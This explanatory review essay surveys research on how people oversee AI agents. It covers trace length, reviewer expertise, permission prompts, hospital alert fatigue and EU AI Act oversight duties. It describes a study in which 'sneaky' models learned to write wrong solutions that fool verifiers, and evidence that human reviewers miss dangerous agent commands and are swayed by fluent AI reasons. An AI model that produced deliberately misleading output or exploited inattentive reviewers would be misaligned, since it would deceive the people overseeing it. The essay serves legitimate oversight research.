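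In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to make text easier to check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions were correct. "Helpful" models learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and "sneaky" models learned to write wrong solutions that fooled it. As training progressed, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky ones.

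The training produced text that was easier for people to check, but also wrong solutions that were more likely to mislead them. The training also requires knowing which solutions are correct, which is easy for a maths problem with a known answer but much harder for an agent's advice or a research report.

Later work labels steps partly by how easy they are to check. *VersaPRM* counts a step as bad if verifying it takes extensive effort, even if the step is correct. Training a museum agent on such labels would encourage it to link each price to the page it came from. The drawback, raised in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, is that graders may penalise valid reasoning because it is hard to follow.

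Grading could also remove the displays that reviewers find most useful. If graders mark down answers that list an assumption, the agent may learn to stop listing assumptions, and users would no longer see the line "Assumed child day price: $16". Developers could instead reward agents for disclosing assumptions, or have a separate program compile the list by comparing each figure with the pages the agent opened. None of these experiments tested either option.

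## Comparisons of specialists and generalists

Graders who reject sound reasoning because they can't follow it might accept it if they knew the subject better. But there is little evidence that specialists can handle a full trace and that everyone else needs a summary, partly because "specialist" can mean several things.

### Three kinds of expertise

A reviewer can have expertise in the subject, in the AI system, or in reviewing itself. In the museum example, a ticket clerk at the museum has subject expertise and knows that children pay $5. Even without seeing any intermediate output, the clerk can reject the claim that the pass saves $40. An engineer who builds agents doesn't know the price, but knows that agents sometimes fill gaps with guesses, and would look for a failed search. An auditor may know nothing about museums or agents, but habitually matches every figure to a document, and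 would notice that no document supports the $16 figure.

The clerk, the engineer and the auditor need different displays to catch the same error. The clerk needs only the final answer, the engineer needs the list of searches and their outcomes, and the auditor needs the prices with links to their sources.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Their 12 participants had domain expertise but little oversight expertise. All had graded exams in psychology or computer science, but none had used AI to help them grade.

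### What expertise could change

Subject expertise should reduce the time it takes to understand each step, which is why the specialist in the 20-step model did best with the full trace. But specialists can also redo the work more quickly, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' account predicts that people check a result only when that takes less effort than redoing it. Suppose a specialist needs 10 minutes to check a trace and 8 minutes to do the task from scratch, while a generalist needs 25 minutes to check it and three hours to do the task. The specialist reads the trace more than twice as fast and still has no reason to open it. (These numbers are invented.)

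Whether a reviewer recognises an error depends on the kind of error. A pharmacist would probably spot a tenfold overdose in a tidy table, while an engineer might not. But the pharmacist could easily miss that the agent had read only the first page of its search results. The result of comparing specialists with generalists therefore depends partly on which errors the researchers chose.

Expertise may also change how willing people are to disagree with the AI, and this willingness is easy to mistake for skill. Suppose two reviewers are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones (both have a d′ of 1). The more trusting one finds 50% of the errors and rejects 16% of the right outputs, while the more suspicious one finds 69% and rejects 31%. In a study that measured only missed errors, the suspicious reviewer would look more skilled.

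Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) note in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* that experts may dismiss AI advice because they are confident in their own judgement or see flaws in the AI's stated reasons, but that their knowledge of the subject may also help them interpret and use the advice better. Familiarity with AI might make people less suspicious of it. In He and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, participants who rated themselves more familiar with language models trusted the AI more and were slightly less accurate.

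### Guidance that helps beginners can hold experts back

Research on learning suggests that the best display for a generalist could be a poor one for a specialist. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews evidence that teaching methods that work well for beginners can lose their benefit for more experienced learners, or even harm them.

Their explanation involves working memory, which can hold only a small amount of new information at once. Beginners have to fit every new detail into it, so guidance that organises the details helps them. Experienced learners have *schemas*, patterns stored in long-term memory that let them handle many details as one. For example, a worked solution to an equation shows a beginner what to do next, but someone who can already solve the equation has to read the solution and reconcile it with their own method.

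More support helps beginners and hinders advanced learners, and both effects are fairly large. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants in a 2025 meta-analysis, which Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises for teachers. With more support, learners with little prior knowledge did better by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with a lot did worse by 0.428. If scores follow a normal curve, a typical beginner with high support would do better than about 69% of beginners with low support. The equivalent figure for advanced learners is about 33%.

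These results come from studies of learning, in which nobody had to find errors in an AI's work. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that "expertise" in this research usually means knowing more than other learners about a specific task, which is very different from being an experienced professional. A student who has finished a chapter on equations could count as an expert.

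It is also unclear whether a longer trace counts as more guidance. Suppose an agent advises a freelancer to claim a spare room as an office for tax purposes, and its trace includes a sentence saying the room must be used only for work and a photo of the room with a guest bed in it. For an accountant, who already knows the rule, the sentence only adds reading, but the photo is evidence that the claim will fail. The freelancer needs both, because the photo means little to someone who doesn't know the rule.

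If a longer trace mostly adds explanations, the expertise reversal effect suggests that it would help the freelancer and slow the accountant down. If it mostly adds documents, the accountant may benefit more. Learning and the Brain says that, in teaching, extra information may give people who know a subject new ideas because they have working memory to spare. A full trace adds both explanations and documents, so research on learning can't predict which reviewer it would help more.

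Expertise reversal therefore supports separating documents from explanations of basic rules more than it supports giving specialists more or less of everything. A display could show the documents to everyone and the explanations only to reviewers who click for them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared explanations on two tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and predicting which type of forest covers a piece of land. Most people feel they know something about crime but very little about how soil and elevation affect trees.

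Wang and Yin tested four common kinds of explanation against three aims: helping people understand the model, notice when it is uncertain, and trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong. On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. On the reoffending task, the most successful explanation listed how much each fact about the defendant raised or lowered the prediction. Explaining what would have to change for the model to predict something else did not seem to help people trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong, although this kind of explanation is supposed to resemble how people explain decisions to each other.

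This fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject to use an explanation. Most people can judge whether a model is right to give great weight to a defendant's earlier convictions, but not whether it is right to give great weight to a soil type they have never heard of.

But the comparison is between two tasks, so any other difference between them could have contributed to the result. Expertise here also meant how much people felt they knew. People who feel they understand crime may be poor at predicting it, and their confidence could lead them to reject good advice. The explanations were short lists and examples from statistical models, so the results are more relevant to a display of reasons and assumptions than to a long agent log.

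In *Visual, Textual or Hybrid*, Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021) compared how lay users and users with more expertise responded to visual and textual explanations of a model's predictions. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood them significantly less well. Combining pictures with text improved lay users' understanding without making the explanations harder to use.

In this case the generalists needed more content, because the text told them how to read the picture. A developer who asked them what they wanted would have given them the version they misread. However, the experiment measured how well people understood the explanation, and people can understand an explanation perfectly and still accept a wrong answer.

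### Radiologists and other doctors

Medicine offers a better comparison, because doctors with different training can review the same case. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to radiologists and to doctors less experienced at reading X-rays. Some of the advice was wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI.

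The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, and the other doctors did not. But wrong advice made participants' diagnoses less accurate whether or not it was labeled as coming from an AI. The radiologists' lower opinion of AI therefore does not show that they were protected from its mistakes.

A later experiment by Gaube and colleagues, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), also varied how much the doctors saw. Some received only the advice, while others also received an X-ray marked to show the relevant area. Doctors were most accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI and included the marked X-ray, and those with less training benefited most.

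The markings directed people to the place that mattered, much as the pointer did in the 20-step model. Radiologists already know where to look, so they have less to gain from the markings.

However, all of the advice in the later experiment was correct, so anything that made doctors follow it would have raised their accuracy. The markings may have helped the less specialised doctors read the X-rays better, or may just have made them trust the advice more. If they only increased trust, the same markings on a wrong diagnosis would mislead the group that seemed to benefit most.

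### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

The largest of these comparisons to use language-model output is a field experiment by Lane and colleagues with MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for social ventures. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals, drawn at random from 531 entries to a 2024 competition on fair access to health care. The evaluators could pass or reject each proposal, and an on-screen timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

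MIT Solve has five criteria for this stage. Three are mostly factual: the project must have at least a prototype, address the competition's theme and use technology. The other two depend more on judgement. The application must be complete and understandable, and it must be good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

GPT-4 assessed each proposal against each criterion separately, writing out its reasoning, a summary of its decision and a percentage for how likely the proposal was to meet the criterion. Lane and colleagues counted anything below 75% as a failure because the organisers wanted to remove more than half of the entries. By this standard, the AI rejected 28 of the 48 proposals and passed 42%, whereas evaluators working without it passed 68%.

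Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI verdict, the AI's verdict on each criterion, or those verdicts with about 200 words of written reasons. Reading 200 words takes most people nearly a minute, a large part of the time available. In all three conditions, evaluators could read the full application and open an AI-written summary of it.

The table gives the share of decisions that matched the AI's verdict, calculated from the reported effects.

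| AI's verdict | Evaluator saw no verdict | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a judgement criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

When the AI rejected a proposal on a judgement criterion, evaluators agreed with it about 12 percentage points more often if they saw its reasons than if they saw only its verdict. The reasons made no clear difference when the AI passed a proposal or rejected it on a factual criterion. This may be because evaluators can check in the application whether a venture has a prototype, whatever the AI writes. They can't look up whether a proposal is "good enough", so a fluent argument has more room to persuade them. Irons and colleagues similarly found that AI explanations of answers about conservation research did more harm when the answers were harder to check.

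#### The split by expertise

Seventy-two of the evaluators counted as experts. Twenty were MIT Solve staff and 52 were reviewers or other affiliates of the organisation. The other 156, whom Lane and colleagues call community screeners, were 113 business undergraduates and 43 people from a leadership programme for low-income students and recent graduates.

Overall, AI verdicts and reasons changed the decisions of experts and non-experts by similar amounts. The extra effect of reasons on judgement criteria was also similar, where experts might have been expected to rely on their own standards. However, when the AI passed a proposal, verdicts with reasons increased agreement by about 13.5 percentage points more among the non-experts than among the experts.

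Lane and colleagues also found that experts made more consistent decisions than non-experts when they saw either no verdict or only the verdict. They don't report the same advantage when experts saw reasons. If the advantage disappeared, seeing reasons may have weakened something that made the experts useful, but this is a guess.

The lack of an overall difference is only weak evidence that experts and students respond to AI similarly. If experts made decisions at the same rate as everyone else, they made about 950 of the roughly 3,000 decisions. The estimated difference between the groups' responses to AI would then be uncertain by roughly eight percentage points either way. The average effect of AI on the pass rate was only nine points, so experts could have been much more resistant than students without the experiment detecting it. The uncertainty is larger for each type of verdict because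 each involves fewer decisions.

How Lane and colleagues defined "expert" matters even more. They counted reviewers as domain experts if they were affiliated with MIT Solve. A staff member who has screened hundreds of applications knows how to review and knows the organisation's standards, but may know little about medicine. The experiment is therefore better evidence about experienced screeners than about doctors or public-health researchers, who might have recognised a proposal that could not work.

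#### Did the reasons improve the decisions?

Moving towards the AI's verdict helps only if the verdict is right. Lane and colleagues compared the evaluators' choices with outside judges' ratings of the proposals. Evaluators who saw only the AI's verdicts chose higher-rated proposals than those who saw no verdicts and those who saw verdicts with reasons.

Later versions of the research differ somewhat. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that both kinds of AI help beat screening without AI, but that reasons increased agreement without improving quality. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version finds that verdicts alone improved decisions and reasons did not, because evaluators who saw reasons rejected more ideas that an expert panel would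 have advanced. (Wright's article describes all 228 evaluators as experienced, but most were students.)

The versions differ on whether verdicts with reasons are better than no AI, but in each, adding reasons to the verdicts made people follow the AI more without helping them choose better proposals. This is probably the experiment's most reliable result, and it supports caution about showing persuasive summaries to either group.

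Comparing how far experts and non-experts moved towards the AI's judgments doesn't establish that they used its reasons equally well. Suppose the AI rejects every proposal in a set, but only half deserve rejection. An expert who changes their mind only about the bad proposals and a student who changes their mind only about the good ones would move towards the AI by the same amount, even though only the expert was right to change their mind.

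#### Expertise in working with AI

Lane and colleagues suggest that the ability to interpret, question and use what an AI produces, which they call AI interaction expertise, may matter more than domain knowledge. Their evidence is recordings of mouse activity from all but the first group of staff.

When the AI rejected a proposal on factual criteria and gave reasons, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. About 2.7 times as many clicks (one unit on a natural log scale) was associated with 33% higher odds of passing the proposal, relative to the pattern without AI. When the AI rejected a proposal on judgement criteria without giving reasons, more clicking was associated with lower odds of passing it.

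Clicks are a poor measure of expertise. Lane and colleagues suggest that people who disagreed with the AI may have clicked through the application to find support for their own view, in which case the disagreement would have caused the clicking. They surveyed evaluators about their earlier experience with AI, but don't report whether those with more experience clicked more. A fairer test would be to train a randomly chosen half of the evaluators to question the AI's reasons, then count how many of the AI's wrong verdicts each half overruled.

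Earlier experiments offer somewhat better evidence that expertise in reviewing matters. In the later round of Jain and colleagues' study, practised graders without help did about as well as newcomers had done with evidence. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught more defects after feedback on their first attempts. Both results suggest that a display's value can change within hours as reviewers learn the task, even if their subject knowledge stays the same.

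### What specialists ask to see

Faas and colleagues asked people who had graded exams what they would want on screen if an AI did the grading. They ran workshops with four groups of three people, two groups from computer science and two from psychology. Each group received a sample solution and 82 answers that a language model had marked, and had 20 minutes to check the marks, or about 15 seconds per answer.

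Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, but soon found this slow and frustrating. One said the layout looked so much like an ordinary exam that "I reverted to old habits". Their subject expertise inclined them to redo the task, as the effort account predicts for people who can do it quickly.

On reflection, they preferred to check fewer answers. They proposed looking at tests with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and cases where a few points decided whether a student failed. All four groups designed ways to sort or group the answers. One participant wanted to start with the marks the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most".

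These specialists also asked for more information about the AI, including confidence scores, accuracy figures, explanations, and highlights on the parts of a student's answer that had decided the mark. Some wanted to see the steps that led to the decision. They wanted more detail about how the AI worked and fewer individual results to check, and a drill-down display could provide both.

Several of their ideas concerned the reviewer's job rather than the amount of output. Two groups left out an accept button for individual tests because they thought it would encourage people to regrade everything. One of those groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. Several of the MIT Solve screeners whom Lane and colleagues interviewed wanted to form their own opinion before they saw the AI's.

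There are good reasons not to treat these requests as a specification. Half of the workshop participants were computer science students aged 20 to 23, who count as specialists only because they know an introductory programming course well. Nobody tested whether the paper designs would help anyone find a wrong mark. Lim and colleagues and Szymanski and colleagues both found that people preferred displays that served them less well, and subject expertise does not obviously prevent this.

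The plan to check only unusual cases also relies on knowing where the AI fails. Participants assumed the AI would do worse at the extremes, but AI was the area in which they had the least experience. If the model often gave confident, average marks to subtly wrong answers, their filters would hide those answers. A developer could reduce this risk by also giving reviewers some randomly chosen answers and recording how many errors they find among them.

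### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies both the amount of trace shown and the reviewer's expertise for a system whose later steps depend on earlier ones. The MIT Solve experiment comes closest, because it compares verdicts with and without reasons for two groups of reviewers. But the reasons were more like a summary than a full trace, and the AI assessed the five criteria separately, so a mistake on one would not carry over to the next.

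Some field studies include people with different levels of experience but have a purpose other than comparing them. *CAIA in Practice* (2026), for example, describes a field evaluation that gave AI assistance to 23 experienced online counsellors and 11 newly qualified ones in order to record how they used it. Fourteen of the experienced counsellors also handled addiction cases, which none of the newcomers did, so only the other nine worked on the same kind of case as the 11 newcomers.

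The claim that specialists benefit more from full traces therefore rests on inference. So does the opposite claim, that specialists need less because they can see errors in the final answer. To test either, researchers would have to measure how much a fuller display helps each group and compare the two gains:

$$(S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{summary}}) - (G_{\text{full}} - G_{\text{summary}})$$

Here *S* and *G* are the shares of errors that specialists and generalists find with each display. A positive result would mean that the full trace helps specialists more than generalists, or harms them less. Researchers would need to compare false alarms in the same way, in case one group had only become more suspicious.

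Such a test needs a large sample. If reviewers find about half of the errors, detecting a 15-percentage-point difference between the two groups' gains with 80% probability takes about 350 judgements of wrong outputs for each combination of group and display, or 1,400 in total. Detecting a difference of the same size between two displays in a single group takes about 350 in total. For comparison, the third agent-log study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24 judgements of wrong outputs per display.

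Specialists are expensive to recruit, but researchers could also use each one as a generalist. If chemists and accountants both reviewed traces from chemistry and accounting tasks, each reviewer would be a specialist on half of the traces and a generalist on the other half. This would separate the effect of subject knowledge from the effects of general reviewing skill and familiarity with AI, which are the same for each person in both halves.

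## What happens in real use

A study that large would be expensive, but people already review agents' work every day. Surveys, interviews and usage records cover far more of these people than any laboratory experiment does, but they mostly record what people say they read or which buttons they click. The developer of the museum agent could count how many parents opened the trace, but not how many noticed the guessed price.

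### What software practitioners say they read

For their October 2026 study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom went on to the questions about permissions and oversight.

Two-thirds of the full sample said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of actions. But 42.1% of the smaller group said they sometimes cut these checks short or skip them because of time, fatigue or information overload. One interviewee said that when they had three hours to deliver some work, they decided, "I'm not going to read anything." Another said that following the reasoning too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user who benefits from it.

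The 42.1% figure is good evidence that people often leave long traces partly unread. It is weaker evidence of overload, because it combines three causes, and someone in a hurry might skip a short trace too. It also doesn't measure how often people skip the reasoning or whether they miss errors as a result.

Self-reports of attention also depend on the wording of the question. In the same survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. Salerno and colleagues recruited people through professional contacts, social media and online forums, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong opinions about agents.

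When asked what they would like instead, respondents mostly chose records of events and limits on the agent:

- 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs.
- 56.1% wanted finer control over what the agent may do or access.
- 47.7% wanted more transparency about the agent's activity.
- 45.8% wanted to see what the agent had accessed.

One interviewee imagined a map of the computer's files that tracked an agent, showing "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw". A survey respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid watching them constantly. Tighter limits could replace some review, because a reviewer doesn't need to check whether an agent deleted files it couldn't reach.

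Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make important actions, unexpected behaviour and accessed resources easier to find, instead of just showing more. That seems sensible, but the survey measured preferences, and in several experiments people preferred one display but found more errors using another.

### How much agents produce

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers usage records from about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session has about four instructions from the user. On average, each instruction set off about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

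People who know more about a task get more to review. An instruction from a novice typically led to 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for one from an expert. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. By the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher.

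Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. People who caught mistakes were therefore more likely to count as experts, so these figures can't establish that experts catch more errors.

In many organisations, specialists also review work that somebody else asked an AI to produce. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang report hearing from an industry panel that someone can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and that a specialist then spends hours correcting it. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". This evidence is anecdotal and concerns finished documents, but a reviewer who can't get through the reports is unlikely to read the traces behind them.

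### Approving and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping, whether it stops by itself or the user interrupts it.

| Measure | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for its actions | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
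| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't prove that they watch closely. Users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who lose confidence in the agent may stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

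Many interruptions are unrelated to errors. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Human involvement also seems to be lower on harder tasks. For agents that other companies had built on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

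According to more recent figures from Anthropic, users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off. Users may reject more plans partly because they pay closer attention to them. But users are also likely to want changes to a plan, so even a perfectly attentive person would probably reject more plans than routine commands.

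Anthropic had to run an experiment to find out whether people catch dangerous actions. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The fall over time may also be partly because testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and so make up more of the later responses. Anthropic, which was again arguing for fewer prompts, doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. Still, a catch rate this low makes it unlikely that the testers read each request carefully.

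Anthropic describes a more general weakness of usage records in a post about sharing its data with outside researchers. A few companies hold most of the data, and they often publish analyses that address only their own questions. A model also sorts the conversations into categories, and its mistakes are hard to catch because the researchers can't read the conversations. In one of the outside projects, researchers at Stanford found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. Editing an output suggests that someone has read it, but they may not have checked its facts.

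### Hospital alerts

Hospitals have some of the best records of what happens when software gives people more to respond to. When a doctor prescribes a drug that could interact badly with another, the software can interrupt with an alert. The doctor can *accept* the alert by cancelling one of the drugs, or override it. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, health care professionals override up to 90% of these alerts.

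In 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own records system with a commercial one. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the six months before the change with the six months after it. (This is a different team from the one that ran the RoboLeader experiments.)

| Measure | Old system | New system |
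|---|---|---|
| Interrupting alerts per 100 drug orders | About 2 | About 11 |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 8.4% |
| Medium alerts accepted | 29.3% | 7.5% |
| All interrupting alerts accepted | 30.7% | 6.2% |

Alerts rose about sixfold, and doctors went from accepting all of the most severe alerts to overriding more than nine in ten. The old system prevented doctors from prescribing the most dangerous combinations and the new one allowed it, so the earlier 100% acceptance rate does not mean that doctors used to pay perfect attention.

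The fall in the overall acceptance rate is also less dramatic than it looks, because doctors accepted about 0.6 alerts per 100 orders before the change and about 0.7 after it. If all the extra alerts had been unimportant, the rate could have fallen this far without doctors ignoring any more of the important ones.

But acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs, so doctors' behaviour did change. For example, they accepted 31.7% of warnings about combining the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin under the old system and 17.9% under the new one.

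The number of alerts seems to explain only a small part of this. In March 2016, the hospital hid the least severe alerts, which halved the number of interruptions. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%, and acceptance of medium ones from 6.9% to 9.2%. Wright and colleagues note that doctors who had stopped trusting the alerts might not start again just because there were fewer.

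They think how the alerts worked mattered more. The old system blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, asked for a reason before allowing a medium-risk one, and showed the mildest warnings as a line of text that didn't interrupt. It warned doctors as soon as they selected a drug. The new system interrupted for every warning and showed severity only by colour, icon and label. It also waited until the doctor was ready to sign, then showed all the warnings together and let the doctor dismiss them with one click.

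An earlier study of the old system supports this explanation. When the hospital first made that system treat the three severity levels differently, acceptance of medium alerts rose from 10% to 29%.

An overridden alert isn't necessarily a missed error. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and classed 68.2% of the overrides as appropriate.

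#### How alerts differ from traces

An alert interrupts reviewers to flag a possible problem that they must respond to, so too many alerts leave them with too many false alarms to dismiss. A trace doesn't interrupt them, flag problems or require a response. Most of its lines describe steps where nothing went wrong, so if it is too long, reviewers have too much text to search.

The hospital results therefore apply more directly to permission prompts and lists of assumptions than to long traces. Suppose the museum agent listed 40 assumptions in the same format, above a button that accepted them all. The parent would probably treat "Assumed child day price: $16" like the other 39. A better design might display the harmless assumptions less prominently and hold back the recommendation to buy the pass until the parent had confirmed the child price.

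### What to store and what to show

Mitchell and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents present their work in a form that suits the agent rather than the person overseeing it. The museum agent's log lists pages in the order the agent opened them, but the parent needs the four prices and quantities behind the $40 saving and the source of each. To find these in the log, the parent has to reconstruct what the agent was doing at every step.

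They also argue that using agents wears down the skills people need to oversee them. If so, longer explanations would give reviewers more to assess while they were becoming less able to assess it.

The first argument has better support than the second. Mitchell and colleagues present no experiment of their own, but the laboratory results on agent logs also suggest that reviewers struggle to connect a list of actions to the question they need to answer. The evidence Mitchell and colleagues give for declining skill comes mostly from personal accounts and from other uses of automation and AI, such as essay writing, so it doesn't establish that people who review agents get worse at finding errors.

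Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations, reasoning traces and audit logs are necessary, but they don't think these tools would solve the problem. They argue that explanations can be wrong or create misplaced trust, and that no display can fix long shifts or a reviewer who doesn't understand the task.

Full records are still essential for audits, even if users read little of them. A developer can keep the display short and store much more than it shows. If the display leaves out the ticket page, the parent can still open it from the stored record, but an auditor can't consult a page that nobody saved.

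The museum agent could therefore store every page, search and tool call, but show the parent only the calculation, the line "No child price found; assumed $16" and a link to the ticket page. Storing full logs carries some risk because they may contain passwords or personal information, but it takes up none of the parent's attention.

This approach could satisfy both the practitioners who skip reasoning text and those who want audit logs. (They may not be the same people. The two shares, 42.1% and 57.9%, add up to 100%, so in principle the groups might not overlap at all.)

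A stored record also makes it possible to check what the display leaves out. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing summaries of traces with the raw action logs. In the museum case, this could show how often summaries leave out failed searches.

They also suggest planting known errors in agents' output to see whether reviewers catch them. This would provide a measure of errors found during ordinary work, which most usage records lack. If reviewers catch about half of the planted errors, an organisation would need to plant around 100 to estimate the catch rate to within 10 percentage points. It would also need to track false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

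### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires that humans be able to oversee *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. This requirement could cover an agent that screens job applicants, but almost certainly not one that compares museum tickets.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page summarises the duty as designing these systems to allow human oversight. As the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya sets out, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

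- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act also requires that overseers can intervene, and can disregard or reverse what the system produces.

Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do. It doesn't set an amount of information to show, so it neither requires a full trace nor rules one out. A short display could be enough if it let people monitor the system and interpret its output, and a full trace might not be if nobody could follow it.

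A display that supports the first ability on the list can also weaken the second. Reasoning text may help an overseer notice unexpected behaviour, but in some experiments it also made people trust the AI more without making them more accurate. A provider would have to test its display with reviewers to know whether it supported both abilities.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, arguing that they would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its testers' low catch rate supports its argument. Article 14 is worded generally enough to allow other kinds of oversight.

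These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. According to the trade association Leaseurope, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, such as medical devices.
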